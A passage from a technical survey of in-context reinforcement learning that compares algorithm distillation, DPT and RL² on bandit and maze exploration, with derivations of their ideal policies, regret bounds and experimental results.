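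The paper attributes this to "pseudo-Thompson Sampling". A network that estimated average rewards accurately would be greedy. But a transformer's estimates may shift with irrelevant details of its context, and these shifts could act like the random draws in Thompson sampling. The paper supports this with repeated runs on the same bandit, each starting from a context full of different random episodes. Choices varied widely between runs at first and became more uniform as evidence accumulated.

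That pattern fits the explanation, but small estimation errors would also produce it. When all arms look about equally good, a slight error decides the choice, and the errors matter less once the arms' records diverge. A good score on a short bandit also doesn't require much exploration. In Duan and colleagues' tests with five arms and 100 pulls, a greedy player scored 74.8 and Thompson sampling scored 74.7. Frozen Lake is more demanding because finding the goal takes several coordinated steps. The score there fell from 0.670 to 0.408 without long-horizon credit.

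Exploration under a discount of 0 is a by-product of training, whatever its mechanism. The network did not copy it from another agent, and the training objective did not include the later rewards it led to. It is therefore closer to DPT's exploration than to RL²'s, even though the network learned from rewards. We need evidence that the training objective included the later rewards from exploration before calling that exploration outcome-driven.

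### When the best policy is not to explore

Even with memory and long-horizon credit, exploring may not be worth its cost. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when it is, using a bandit with two arms. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average reward $\mu$ that changes from task to task, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$. Individual rewards vary around $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_l$. An agent with $T$ pulls tries the uncertain arm $n$ times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. Its expected return is:

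$$-n + (T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mu \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat{\mu} > 0)\right]$$

The first term is the reward lost by exploring, which averages 1 per pull. The second is the gain from playing the uncertain arm for the remaining $T-n$ pulls if its estimated average $\hat{\mu}$ is above zero. If good arms are rare, rewards are noisy or few pulls remain, the best value of $n$ is zero.

RL² networks trained under many combinations of $\sigma_p$, $\sigma_l$ and $T$ largely followed this calculation. Where exploring was worthwhile, they tried the uncertain arm and responded to the results. Elsewhere they always took the safe arm, even in tasks where the uncertain arm happened to be better.

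Near the boundary between these two regimes, the strategy a network learned depended partly on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting points in a setting where exploring had a slightly higher expected return. Some explored, while others never tried the uncertain arm. Far from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. Near the boundary, the return has two separate peaks, one for exploring and one for playing safe, and training can end on the lower one.

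The length of play in training, or lifetime, also affected how networks behaved in a 6 × 6 grid with three kinds of goal. The smallest reward was always in the same place, while the two larger ones moved from task to task. Networks trained with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched first for the medium reward and then, given enough time, for the large one. A network's return fell when its lifetime in testing was longer or shorter than in training, so a network that had correctly learned not to explore in short lifetimes still did not explore when it had time to do so.

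### How return training suppresses exploration

In the boundary cases, exploring was only slightly better than playing safe. Norman and Clune (2023, revised 2024) found in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that return training can also miss exploration that would be much more valuable. They traced this failure to problems where exploring reduces immediate reward and helps later only if the agent reliably exploits what it finds.

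The two buttons have both properties, and training can fail on them in four steps:

1. At first, the network presses buttons at random. If the right button pays 3, the network is no more likely to press it again.
2. Exploring therefore lowers its return. A first press on the right followed by nine random presses earns 8.63 on average, compared with 8.88 after a first press on the left.
3. The updates make presses on the right rarer.
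4. With fewer such presses, the network sees fewer wins on the right and has little chance to learn to repeat them. It settles on the left button and collects 10, although 14.25 was possible.

The outcome is not inevitable in such a simple task, because the same updates also teach the network to repeat a winning press. If the network learns this before it stops pressing the right button, exploration starts to increase its return, and training reinforces exploration. This may be why runs with identical settings can end differently.

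Norman and Clune's simplest test was a ten-armed bandit with 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. The other arms' average rewards are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the best of the nine usually pays well over 1 on average. Four of five RL² runs learned to pull only the first arm, so each collected a total reward of 50. The fifth did better, which raised the average across the five runs to 56.1.

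In a control version, the first arm gave a reward of 0, so trying the others meant giving up no reward. RL² then scored 117.9, more than twice its score in the original version, although the bandit offered less reward. This comparison is the best evidence for the trap, since it shows that RL² could learn to explore these bandits when exploring did not reduce immediate reward.

The other two domains were mazes. Dark Treasure Rooms is a 9 × 9 grid with eight invisible objects, each worth between −4 and 2. An unknown object is worth −1 on average, but a third of the objects are positive, with an average value of 1. If an agent visits an unknown object and returns to it in $m$ later episodes only if it is positive, its total reward from that object is $-1 + m/3$ on average. This total is positive only when $m$ is greater than three, and ten episodes allow up to nine return visits. In the control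 version, no object has a negative value.

In Ray Maze, the agent navigates by measuring its distance from the walls. It can see three goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 with 30 per cent probability and −1 otherwise. A first visit therefore gives an average reward of −0.4, and the best possible strategy gets a total reward of at most 0.64 over the whole trial.

The maze tests also included two other methods trained on returns. VariBAD maintains an explicit estimate of which task it is in, and HyperX adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training. In the table, "costly" marks versions in which exploring reduces immediate reward.

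| Method | Bandit, costly | Bandit, control | Treasure Rooms, costly | Treasure Rooms, control | Ray Maze, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – | – |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |

In the version of Treasure Rooms that penalizes exploration, RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still, and in Ray Maze they turned on the spot. More training did not help. In a HyperX run ten times as long, the agent still stopped moving as its novelty bonus faded.

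Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull its informative arm, even though pulling it also reduced immediate reward. One likely reason is that an agent in their task could use what it learned much less reliably and still benefit from exploring. An agent that pulled the informative arm first, then followed its clue on 8 per cent of later pulls and otherwise acted at random, would earn more than one that never used the clue. In Norman and Clune's bandit, an agent that tried each uncertain arm once would have to return to the best one on more than a third of later pulls to beat the fixed arm. Wang and colleagues also began training with a strong bonus for varied actions and reduced it to zero, which kept the network trying different arms while it learned to use the clue.

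### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Norman and Clune's remedy is to train two policies that share most of one transformer. The explore policy plays an episode, which is added to the context, and the exploit policy then uses that context to play one episode. The exploit episode's return scores both policies, so reward lost while exploring no longer counts against the explore policy. After training, they use new tasks to search for the best number of episodes to explore before switching to the exploit policy for the rest. In the Treasure Rooms where exploring can lose reward, the best number was two out of ten.

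Each policy learns by imitating its own successes. An exploit episode is a success if it matches or beats the best exploit return so far in that task, and an explore episode is a success if the exploit episode after it sets a new best. A copy of the network learns to predict the actions in these episodes and periodically replaces the original. Unlike AD, First-Explore does not imitate another algorithm. It starts from random behaviour and keeps what led to higher returns, so its exploration is outcome-driven even though it is trained to predict actions.

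The separation has drawbacks. The explore policy has no incentive to avoid harm, which Norman and Clune consider a danger for physical robots. It also learns to help only the next exploit episode, so it may neglect exploration whose benefits come later.

Earlier researchers had described parts of the problem that Norman and Clune call previously unrecognized. In *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) observed that RL² agents in a grid world stopped exploring after finding one goal square. Their variant, E-RL², sets the rewards from designated exploration episodes to zero when it computes the update, though the network still receives those rewards as input. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this leaves fewer rewards to learn from during training.

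*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes how learning to explore and learning to exploit depend on each other. For example, a robot chef has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook, and it can't learn to cook without ingredients. The paper's method gives the exploit policy a label identifying each training task, so it can learn before the explore policy works well. In this setting, rewards during the exploration episode don't count. Norman and Clune added the case where exploring itself lowers reward, along with control versions that isolate the effect of that loss.

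Later researchers have also changed which rewards count. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) trains an agent to identify the correct hypothesis and gives no reward until the last step, so early actions matter only for the information they yield. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the idea behind E-RL² to a language model that searches for answers, and reports that it helped on a benchmark that requires several rounds of searching. Return alone can still be a weak training signal for language models. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained only on bandit rewards did worse than models trained on signals from UCB.

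*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) addresses exploration during training. Its objective scores a policy by the best of several tries. Suppose only one of two arms gives a reward, and there is a 75 per cent chance that it is the first. With one try, the best policy always picks the first arm. With two, the best policy picks it on only 75 per cent of tries, which raises the chance of at least one success from 0.75 to about 0.81. On four simplified Atari games, agents trained with this objective and no exploration bonus outperformed standard agents that had one. RL² lacks such continued variety during training once it is caught in the trap, but these agents learned single games, so it remains unclear whether the objective would restore exploration within a context.

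Training on returns produces exploration when tasks last long enough for the network to benefit from what it learns, the network can remember what it found, and early actions get credit for later rewards. If exploring also lowers immediate reward, the network must learn to exploit its discoveries before the updates eliminate the behaviour that produces them. A return-trained network that doesn't explore may therefore have learned correctly that exploring isn't worthwhile, or it may have missed a much better strategy. Telling these cases apart requires more than the network's behaviour: either a calculation of the best achievable return, as in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, or a competent explorer's score on the same tasks.

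## What each training objective converges to in theory

With unlimited data, a large enough network and an optimizer that finds the best weights, AD reproduces its source algorithm, DPT performs posterior sampling, and RL² reaches the Bayes-optimal policy. These policies differ even on a bandit task with two arms and two pulls, so some differences between trained networks come from their objectives and would remain however long the networks were trained.

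### Three ideal policies

Let $h$ be the record of a task so far, including the current observation. An ideal AD network gives each action the probability that the source algorithm would give it after the same record:

$$\pi_{\text{AD}}(a \mid h) = P_{\text{source}}(a \mid h)$$

This requires a context long enough to hold everything the source's choice depends on.

An ideal DPT network averages over the tasks $M$ that are still possible:

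$$\pi_{\text{DPT}}(a \mid h) = \sum_M P(M \mid h)\, \pi^*_M(a \mid h)$$

Here $\pi^*_M$ is the policy of an expert that knows the task is $M$. Drawing an action from this average is posterior sampling.

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, derive both limits from one result. A network trained to predict an expert's actions converges to the expert's average behaviour, given the network's input. AD's source chooses actions from the same record the network is given, so the network converges to the source's own behaviour. DPT's expert is also given the task, so the network converges to an average of the expert's actions over the tasks that could have produced the record, and its action probabilities reflect uncertainty about the task.

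The ideal RL² policy comes from a different calculation. With $k$ steps left, the value of an action is

$$Q_k(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(h', a') \;\middle|\; h, a \right]$$

where $r$ is the next reward, $h'$ is the record extended by the result, and $Q_0$ is zero. The policy takes the action with the highest value. The expectation uses the same beliefs about the task as DPT does, but the later choices inside it depend on the extended record. An action therefore gets credit for any information that improves those choices.

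Ortega, Wang and colleagues described this contrast in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), four years before DPT. Training on expert actions produces a Thompson sampler, which predicts the expert as well as possible but is not Bayes-optimal. Training on reward aims at the Bayes-optimal policy, which they consider far harder to learn.

### Two arms and a few pulls

Arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm B is equally likely to give 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, so pulling it once reveals which. The player knows all this but has not yet tried B.

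With one pull left, nothing learned can improve a later choice, so the Bayes-optimal policy picks A and earns 0.6. Posterior sampling samples a reward of 1 for B half the time, so it picks each arm with probability 0.5 and earns 0.55 on average. A source algorithm that always tries an untried arm picks B and earns 0.5 on average.

With two pulls left, a first pull of B earns 0.5 on average. The second pull earns 1 if B was good and 0.6 if the player returns to A, for an average of 0.8. The total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for pulling A twice, so the Bayes-optimal policy now starts with B. Posterior sampling starts with B only half the time. When it starts with A, it collects 0.6 and faces the one-pull problem again, for an average total of 1.15. Its overall average is 1.225.

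| Policy | One pull | Two pulls | Ten pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal (ideal RL²) | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Posterior sampling (ideal DPT) | 0.55 | 1.225 | 7.5 |
| Always try the untried arm (ideal AD with this source) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| Never explore | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

Only the Bayes-optimal policy changes its first choice when the number of pulls changes. The source matches it at two and ten pulls because trying B happens to be right in both cases. If A's reward were 0.9, trying B would lose 0.4 on average and gain an average of only 0.05 on each later pull, so it would be worthwhile only with at least ten pulls left. The source would still try B with two pulls left, averaging a total of 1.45 when choosing A twice would give 1.8. Posterior sampling would still pick B half the time, because B would still have an even chance of being the better arm. Its choice depends on that probability,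 not on the size of the possible gain or the number of pulls left. An AD network would account for those two factors only if its source did.

Over a long run, posterior sampling loses little by this. In the original example, it pulls A once on average before it first tries B, so its average total loss stays below 0.2 however many pulls there are. Long bandit runs are therefore a poor way to tell an ideal DPT network from an ideal RL² network, though short runs can separate them clearly.

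### An informative action that no expert takes

The difference is larger and lasts longer when the best way to gather information is an action with no other use. Suppose a prize stays behind one of ten doors, and opening that door gives a reward of 1 each time. A sign next to the doors shows which door is right, but reading it takes a round and gives no reward.

Over ten rounds, a player who reads the sign first collects 9. A posterior sampler opens doors in random order until it finds the prize and collects 5.5 on average. It ignores the sign, just as Thompson sampling ignored the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The formula for $\pi_{\text{DPT}}$ averages the expert's probability of reading the sign over possible tasks, and that probability is zero in every task, so the result is zero regardless of the amount of data or the size of the network.

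An ideal DPT network could still use the sign. If its training contexts came from an agent that sometimes read the sign at random, the network would have learned that the expert always chooses the door named on the sign. Given a record of someone else reading the sign, it would go straight to the prize.

An AD network's behavior depends on its source. UCB would treat the sign as an eleventh arm and try it once, but it keeps only a tally of rewards, so it would ignore the message. A network that copied UCB would therefore read the sign and then search the doors anyway. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that learns a single task from scratch would also gain little from reading the sign, because its prize never moves and it can simply learn the right door. An AD network would learn to read the sign and act on it only if its source did both. A hand-written search routine or a network already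 trained on many such tasks might do so.

The RL² objective credits reading the sign with the rewards that follow, so its optimal policy reads the sign whenever at least two rounds remain.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar case on a grid with four coloured buses, whose destinations varied from task to task and were all shown on a map. To rule out poor training as an explanation, they calculated the return of an exact posterior sampler, with the true beliefs and the best policy for each task. It still fell short of the optimum, because the best route to a known goal uses one bus and never visits the map. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* attributes this limitation to using one policy for both exploring and exploiting. Liu and colleagues' method learned to visit the map. The other return-trained networks they tested could also have represented this behaviour, but two of them earned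 no more than an agent that never explored.

### Why DPT's limit is posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues proved the result for DPT. Let $D$ be the record of earlier interactions with a task $M$, and let $\xi$ be a sequence of states and actions in the next episode. Their Theorem 1 states that the network and a posterior sampler produce every such sequence with the same probability:

$$P_{\text{DPT}}(\xi \mid D, M) = P_{\text{posterior sampling}}(\xi \mid D, M)$$

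The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. **Exact fit.** For every input, the network's output equals the true probability of each expert action in the training distribution.
2. **Coverage.** The training distribution includes every context and query state that can come up.
3. **Compliance.** Hidden facts about the task never influence the actions in the training contexts.

For a bandit, the proof takes two steps. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a task given a record of $n$ pulls is

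$$P(M \mid D) \;\propto\; P(M) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(r_j \mid a_j, M)\; P(a_j \mid D_{j-1})$$

The last factor is the probability that the data-collecting algorithm chose $a_j$. Under compliance, this factor is the same for every task, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the rewards, which is exactly the posterior that a posterior sampler uses.

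The second step assumes an exact fit, so the network's probability for an action equals the total posterior probability of the tasks in which that action is best. A posterior sampler takes the action when it draws one of those tasks, which happens with the same probability.

In longer episodes, the network must also stick to one guess about the task until the episode ends, so the version in the proof receives its own moves in the current episode as a second input. In training, these moves come from the expert, so the network learns to favour the tasks whose expert would have made the same moves. These are the tasks that the sampler may have drawn. The proof then shows, one step at a time, that the network and the sampler still match.

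*Shaking the foundations* described this same inference as self-delusion, in which a network treats its own actions as an expert's. Here it does no harm, because it only makes the network keep the same guess for an episode. Afterwards the actions enter the main record, where the network does not use them as evidence.

### The regret bound and the mismatch factor

Once DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling, known guarantees for posterior sampling apply to it. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and average rewards between 0 and 1, Lee and colleagues bound the expected regret over $K$ episodes:

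$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}] \;\le\; \tilde{O}\left(C\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\right)$$

The notation $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Since the bound grows with the square root of $K$, playing four times as many episodes halves the bound on average regret per episode.

The factor $C$ accounts for a mismatch between training and test tasks. It must be at least as large as the ratio of a task's probability in testing to its probability in training, for every task:

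$$\frac{P_{\text{test}}(M)}{P_{\text{train}}(M)} \le C$$

No task then counts more than $C$ times as heavily in the test average as in the training average, so the expected regret at test time is at most $C$ times the expected regret in training. If the training goals are spread evenly over a room of 100 squares and the test goals evenly over ten of them, each test goal is ten times as common as in training, so $C$ is 10.

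If a test goal never appeared in training, no finite $C$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee. Lee and colleagues tested this case in Dark Room, using 80 squares as training goals and holding out the other 20. DPT found the held-out goals, but its success depended on how the network generalized between neighbouring squares, which the theory doesn't cover.

The equivalence helps explain why DPT can outperform the algorithm that collected its data. The network's prior comes from the training tasks, so it can include regularities that algorithm ignored. When $d$ hidden factors determine the average rewards of all $A$ arms, Lee and colleagues' regret bound for DPT is $\tilde{O}(d\sqrt{K})$ over $K$ pulls. The standard bound for a Thompson sampler that treats the arms as unrelated is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{AK})$, which is much larger when there are many arms and few factors.

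### Whether the data collector matters

Because of the cancelling step in the proof, all compliant collectors that can produce the same records lead to the same ideal network. In experiments with finite data, the collector had a small effect. With the same expert labels, contexts from random behaviour led to marginally worse performance than contexts from PPO agents in some settings.

Lin and colleagues proved a bound that shows where the collector comes back in. With $n$ training histories of $T$ steps and rewards between −1 and 1, the expected total reward of the trained network differs from that of its ideal limit by at most

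$$c\,T^2 \sqrt{R}\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different behaviours the network can represent, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of them is from the ideal limit. The factor $T^2$ allows for small imitation errors that build up over a run. $R$ measures how much the collector's records differ from those that the ideal policy would produce:

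$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ideal}}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_{\text{ideal}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{P_{\text{collector}}(a_t \mid h_t)}\right]$$

In AD, the source that collects the data is also the ideal limit, so $R$ is 1. In DPT, $R$ can be very large. In the earlier example with three doors, the contexts came from an agent that opened doors at random. An ideal DPT network finds the prize and then opens the same door every time, which a random agent rarely does. Over ten rounds, $R$ is 13,122, which makes the bound about 115 times looser than if $R$ were 1. Each further round triples $R$.

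This is a worst-case bound, and a real network may learn to stay with a winning door from far fewer examples, but there is still a trade-off. AD trains on the kind of records its ideal limit will encounter, but that limit is only as good as the source, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, no number of histories will make the AD network perform well if the source performs poorly. DPT's limit doesn't depend on the collector's skill, but a poor collector may make the limit harder to reach.

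### What transformers can compute

These limits are relevant to transformers only if a transformer can compute the policies involved. Lin and colleagues proved that it can in several cases by specifying suitable weights. For linear bandits, in which a few shared factors determine the rewards, their transformers approximate Thompson sampling and a slightly randomized version of LinUCB. In the LinUCB construction, successive layers run steps of gradient descent to fit the factors to the rewards in the context. For tasks with several steps per episode, another construction computes a randomized version of UCB-VI, which extends UCB's optimism to such tasks.

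These constructions are far larger than the networks that researchers train. The one for UCB-VI has $2H + 8$ layers, each with a number of attention heads (parallel units that combine information from different positions in the context) proportional to $HS^2A$. For Lee and colleagues' Dark Room, with 100 steps, 100 squares and five actions, the construction has 208 layers and $HS^2A$ is 5 million. Their DPT network for this room had four layers with four heads each. It must have learned to act well in a way that needs a much smaller network, perhaps one that works only for rooms of that kind.

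The theory also requires far more data than is used in practice. Lin and colleagues' guarantee for imitating LinUCB needs about $T^{6.5}A^3$ histories, ignoring constants and logarithms, before the imitation error is as small as LinUCB's own regret. For $A = 10$ arms and $T = 200$ rounds, that is about $10^{18}$ histories. Lee and colleagues trained their DPT network for linear bandits of that size on a million examples.

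### What training is known to find

The proofs by Lee, Lin and their colleagues assume that training finds the best-fitting network. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* drops this assumption for one small network. Its teacher is SARSA, which estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of numbers that describe the situation and the action. If $\phi_i$ is the list of these numbers at step $i$ and $w$ is the list of weights, the update over $n$ steps is

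$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left[\,r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w^\top\phi_{i+1} - w^\top\phi_i\,\right]\phi_i$$

The bracket compares the value estimated at step $i$ with a better-informed estimate one step later, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The update sums products of quantities from different steps, and linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers, also sums products over positions in the context. One layer of linear attention can therefore compute the update exactly, and the paper gives the weights. A similar construction works for actor-critic learning.

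The paper then analyses training that penalizes the squared difference between the network's update and SARSA's. The loss falls exponentially and the weights converge to values that compute SARSA exactly, provided that the network starts close enough to a correct solution and the training tasks are varied enough for every relevant error in the weights to affect the loss. In the experiments, training started from small random weights, and the learned weights matched the predicted structure almost perfectly after 5,000 random tasks.

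The proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps and doesn't extend to softmax attention, the standard kind. In experiments with softmax attention, the network failed to match its teacher. A hand-written rule does the exploring, so the result covers learning rules but not exploration strategies.

For return training, the evidence comes mostly from experiments. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on prediction and bandit tasks. The two behaved alike, and their internal computations were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues also showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of this kind of training, so a network that became Bayes-optimal would stay that way. Training is not guaranteed to make a network Bayes-optimal,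 however, and it failed to do so for the networks that settled on a safe arm in Norman and Clune's bandit.

### How far trained networks fall from the limits

As one check on whether trained DPT networks are posterior samplers, Chen and colleagues tested whether the networks' action probabilities depend only on certain totals, as any posterior sampler's must in the bandits they used. In an ordinary bandit, these totals are the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. They changed records without changing the totals, either by sorting the pulls by reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with its average plus balanced noise. Each test compared the network's action probabilities before and after the change on 5,000 bandits. The probabilities shifted systematically in every test, which would not happen with a posterior sampler.

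The second property, the martingale property, is that beliefs must not drift in a predictable direction. If a posterior sampler now gives arm 3 a probability of 0.18, the probabilities it would give that arm after further pulls must also average 0.18 across the outcomes it predicts. Testing this requires a network that predicts rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants of DPT and had each generate its own continuations. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in an existing record. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed all but two.

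DPT′'s failure is weak evidence, because even a perfect version of it could fail. In the two-armed example with B untried, an ideal network gives B a probability of 0.5 of being best. Half the time, it would predict that B is best and yields 1, and after adding that result to its record it would give B a probability of 1. The other half, it would predict that A is best and yields 0.6, which would leave B at 0.5. The average is 0.75 rather than 0.5, so the test would reject an ideal network. This happens because DPT′ simulates only pulls of the best arm. GDPT is the better test, since it learns to continue ordinary records, such as those of a Thompson sampler.

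Part of DPT's failure on the first property could come from sensitivity to the order of the record. Chen and colleagues checked this with an architecture whose output does not depend on that order. The architecture passed the sorting test by construction but still failed when they replaced the rewards.

None of these tests measures how much the errors reduce reward. With thousands of samples, even a small systematic shift becomes statistically significant. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling.

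The altered records probably expose errors that training did little to correct. A run of pulls sorted from worst to best almost never occurs by chance, so a bad prediction there hardly affects the loss. Theorem 1 assumes an exact fit for every input, but Lee and colleagues' supporting argument is about average error. More data reduces the average error over the training distribution, but the error on a rare record can stay large.

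The three objectives also differ in which records they cover. AD trains on records that its source produces, and DPT on whatever its collector produces, which can be very varied. The RL² objective depends only on records that the network itself produces. In the two-armed example with two pulls, a Bayes-optimal network always starts with B, so what it would do after starting with A doesn't affect its return. If it were forced to start with A, the objective would not guarantee a sensible second pull. A DPT network trained on random pulls has to predict well after either start. In practice, an RL² network also encounters records that it later stops producing, because it acts largely at random early in training, and it may retain what it learned from them. Ortega and colleagues (2019) note that accuracy on records that never occurred in training depends on how well the network generalizes, especially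 when the record is longer than any it trained on.

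## Imitation-trained and return-trained agents compared in bandits and mazes

Two papers tested imitation-trained networks and RL² on the same tasks. Laskin and colleagues compared AD with RL² in 2022, and Lee and colleagues compared DPT with both in 2023. The networks and tasks were small by current standards, and the methods differed in more than their training targets. In the most striking result, AD still worked on a bandit after a change that made RL² fail.

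### A bandit with its rewards reversed

The test used the ten-armed bandit described earlier, in which the better rewards moved from mostly odd-numbered arms in training to mostly even-numbered arms in the test, with a 95-to-5 split each time. Each game lasted 100 pulls. AD learned from UCB's histories and RL² from its own returns. Laskin and colleagues converted each agent's total reward $r$ to a score:

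$$\text{score} = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{UCB}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

Random pulls therefore score 0 and UCB scores 1. AD and RL² both learned reliably on bandits like those in training. After the reversal, AD did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation failed. The paper shows the scores only in a graph. RL² used a recurrent network and AD used a transformer, but RL² generally did no better with a transformer, so the architecture is unlikely to explain the gap.

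Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, repeated the reversal with a modified version of AD. In 95 per cent of their training bandits, odd arms had success rates between 0.5 and 1 and even arms had rates between 0 and 0.5. In the other 5 per cent, the ranges were swapped. The source algorithm was Thompson sampling, which they ran for 300 pulls on each of 10,000 bandits with 4 to 20 arms. The trained network's regret was close to Thompson sampling's both when the high rates moved to the even arms and when all arms drew their rates from the same range. They did not test a return-trained network, so their result supports the finding about AD but not the one about RL².

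### Similar final returns in mazes

Laskin and colleagues also compared the methods in three dark rooms (Dark Room, its harder version and Dark Key-to-Door) and in a water maze. In the water maze, the agent sees a three-dimensional scene as pixels and looks for a hidden platform. They trained each method five times and tested each trained network with 20 random seeds.

| | Dark rooms | Water maze |
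|---|---|---|
| AD's training data | 2,000 histories from A3C | 4,000 histories from DQN |
| RL²'s training budget | 1 billion steps | 1 billion steps |
| Episodes per RL² training trial | 10 | 30 |
| Length of the test | 1,000 episodes | 160 episodes |
| AD's final return | Matched RL² | Within 13 per cent of RL² |

Laskin and colleagues used RL²'s final return as an approximate upper bound for algorithm distillation (AD). They considered the methods "not directly comparable" because RL² interacts with the environment during training and AD does not. The amounts of environment interaction are also hard to compare, because AD's training data came from source algorithms that had already done the exploring.

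Final returns are a poor measure of how efficiently either network explored. RL² trained on trials of 10 episodes in the dark rooms, so its objective favoured finding the goal within 10 episodes. AD had up to 1,000 episodes in the test, enough for even an inefficient search to find one square among 81. The maze results show that an imitator can eventually perform about as well as a return-trained network on a familiar kind of task. They do not test robustness, because the test tasks came from the same family as the training tasks and included nothing like the bandit's reversal.

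### DPT against AD and RL²

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on the 20 Dark Room goals held out of training. The agents started each new task with no record of it. DPT solved the tasks faster than AD on average and reached a higher final return than RL². PPO, which had to learn each task from scratch, made little progress in 40 episodes.

A second test used Miniworld, a simulated room with a differently coloured box in each corner. The agent sees 25 × 25 pixel images and earns reward only near one of the boxes, whose colour it has to discover. DPT again learned more efficiently than AD and RL². But all four possible tasks, one per colour, appeared in training, so the test measures learning from images and not generalization to new tasks.

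The comparison with RL² was uneven. Lee and colleagues trained RL² to adapt within four episodes and reported its return after those four, while DPT and AD continued for 40. In Dark Room, RL² had a single hidden layer of 32 units, while the transformers had four layers. Only DPT learned from optimal actions. RL² already had a lower return on the training goals, and all three methods performed about as well on the held-out goals as on the training goals, so its lower return does not indicate that it generalized worse.

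The comparison between DPT and AD was better controlled. Lee and colleagues ran PPO for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals, and AD learned from the resulting histories. The version of DPT that used PPO's actions as labels drew its contexts from the same runs and still outperformed AD.

DPT may have outperformed AD because of its training target. Both performed well when given expert records from a new task, but DPT did better when given random walks, because it is trained to predict a competent agent's action, while AD only has to predict an improvement on the random walk. AD's context may also have been too short. It held 100 steps, or one episode, and Laskin and colleagues had found that near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. Lee and colleagues partly compensated by training AD to predict actions from 100 episodes later, the best of three intervals they tried.

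More recent results do not consistently favor AD or DPT. Ma and colleagues found that their version of AD with compressed memory outperformed DPT in Dark Room. DPT did better in Dark Key-to-Door, which they attribute to AD's PPO source being far from optimal there. Polubarov and colleagues report that their large DPT-style network generalized better to held-out tasks than earlier large AD networks. Since both methods train by imitation, the gap between them shows how much performance depends on what a network imitates.

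### Where the robustness comes from

AD may explore more robustly than RL² on the reversed bandit because of its teacher, UCB, rather than because it was trained by imitation. UCB applies the same formula to every arm and has no prior about which arms give more reward. An AD network that reproduces UCB from the full record has no such prior either. RL² was trained to maximise reward on bandits where odd arms were usually better, so favouring them was the right strategy.

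Wang and colleagues had shown in 2016 that return-trained networks acquire such priors. They trained networks on two-armed bandits with 100 pulls and tested them on other distributions of bandits. The two arms' success rates were independent in some distributions and linked in others, where they always added up to 1, so a failure on one arm was as good a sign for the other arm as a success on that other arm. Networks trained on linked arms did better than networks trained on independent arms when tested on linked arms, and worse when tested on independent arms.

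This is because, when the arms are linked, pulling either one is equally informative, so the best policy is to play the one that the evidence favours. If the arms are instead independent, with success rates of 0.8 and 0.9, a network following this policy could start on the worse arm, keep succeeding and never try the other.

The same policy is optimal for every set of linked arms that Wang and colleagues used. As expected, networks trained on rates of 0.1 and 0.9 or of 0.25 and 0.75 did well when the rates were 0.4 and 0.6. Networks trained on 0.4 and 0.6, however, did relatively poorly on the easier bandits. This failure must come from imperfect training, since the prior they should have learned would not have hurt their performance there.

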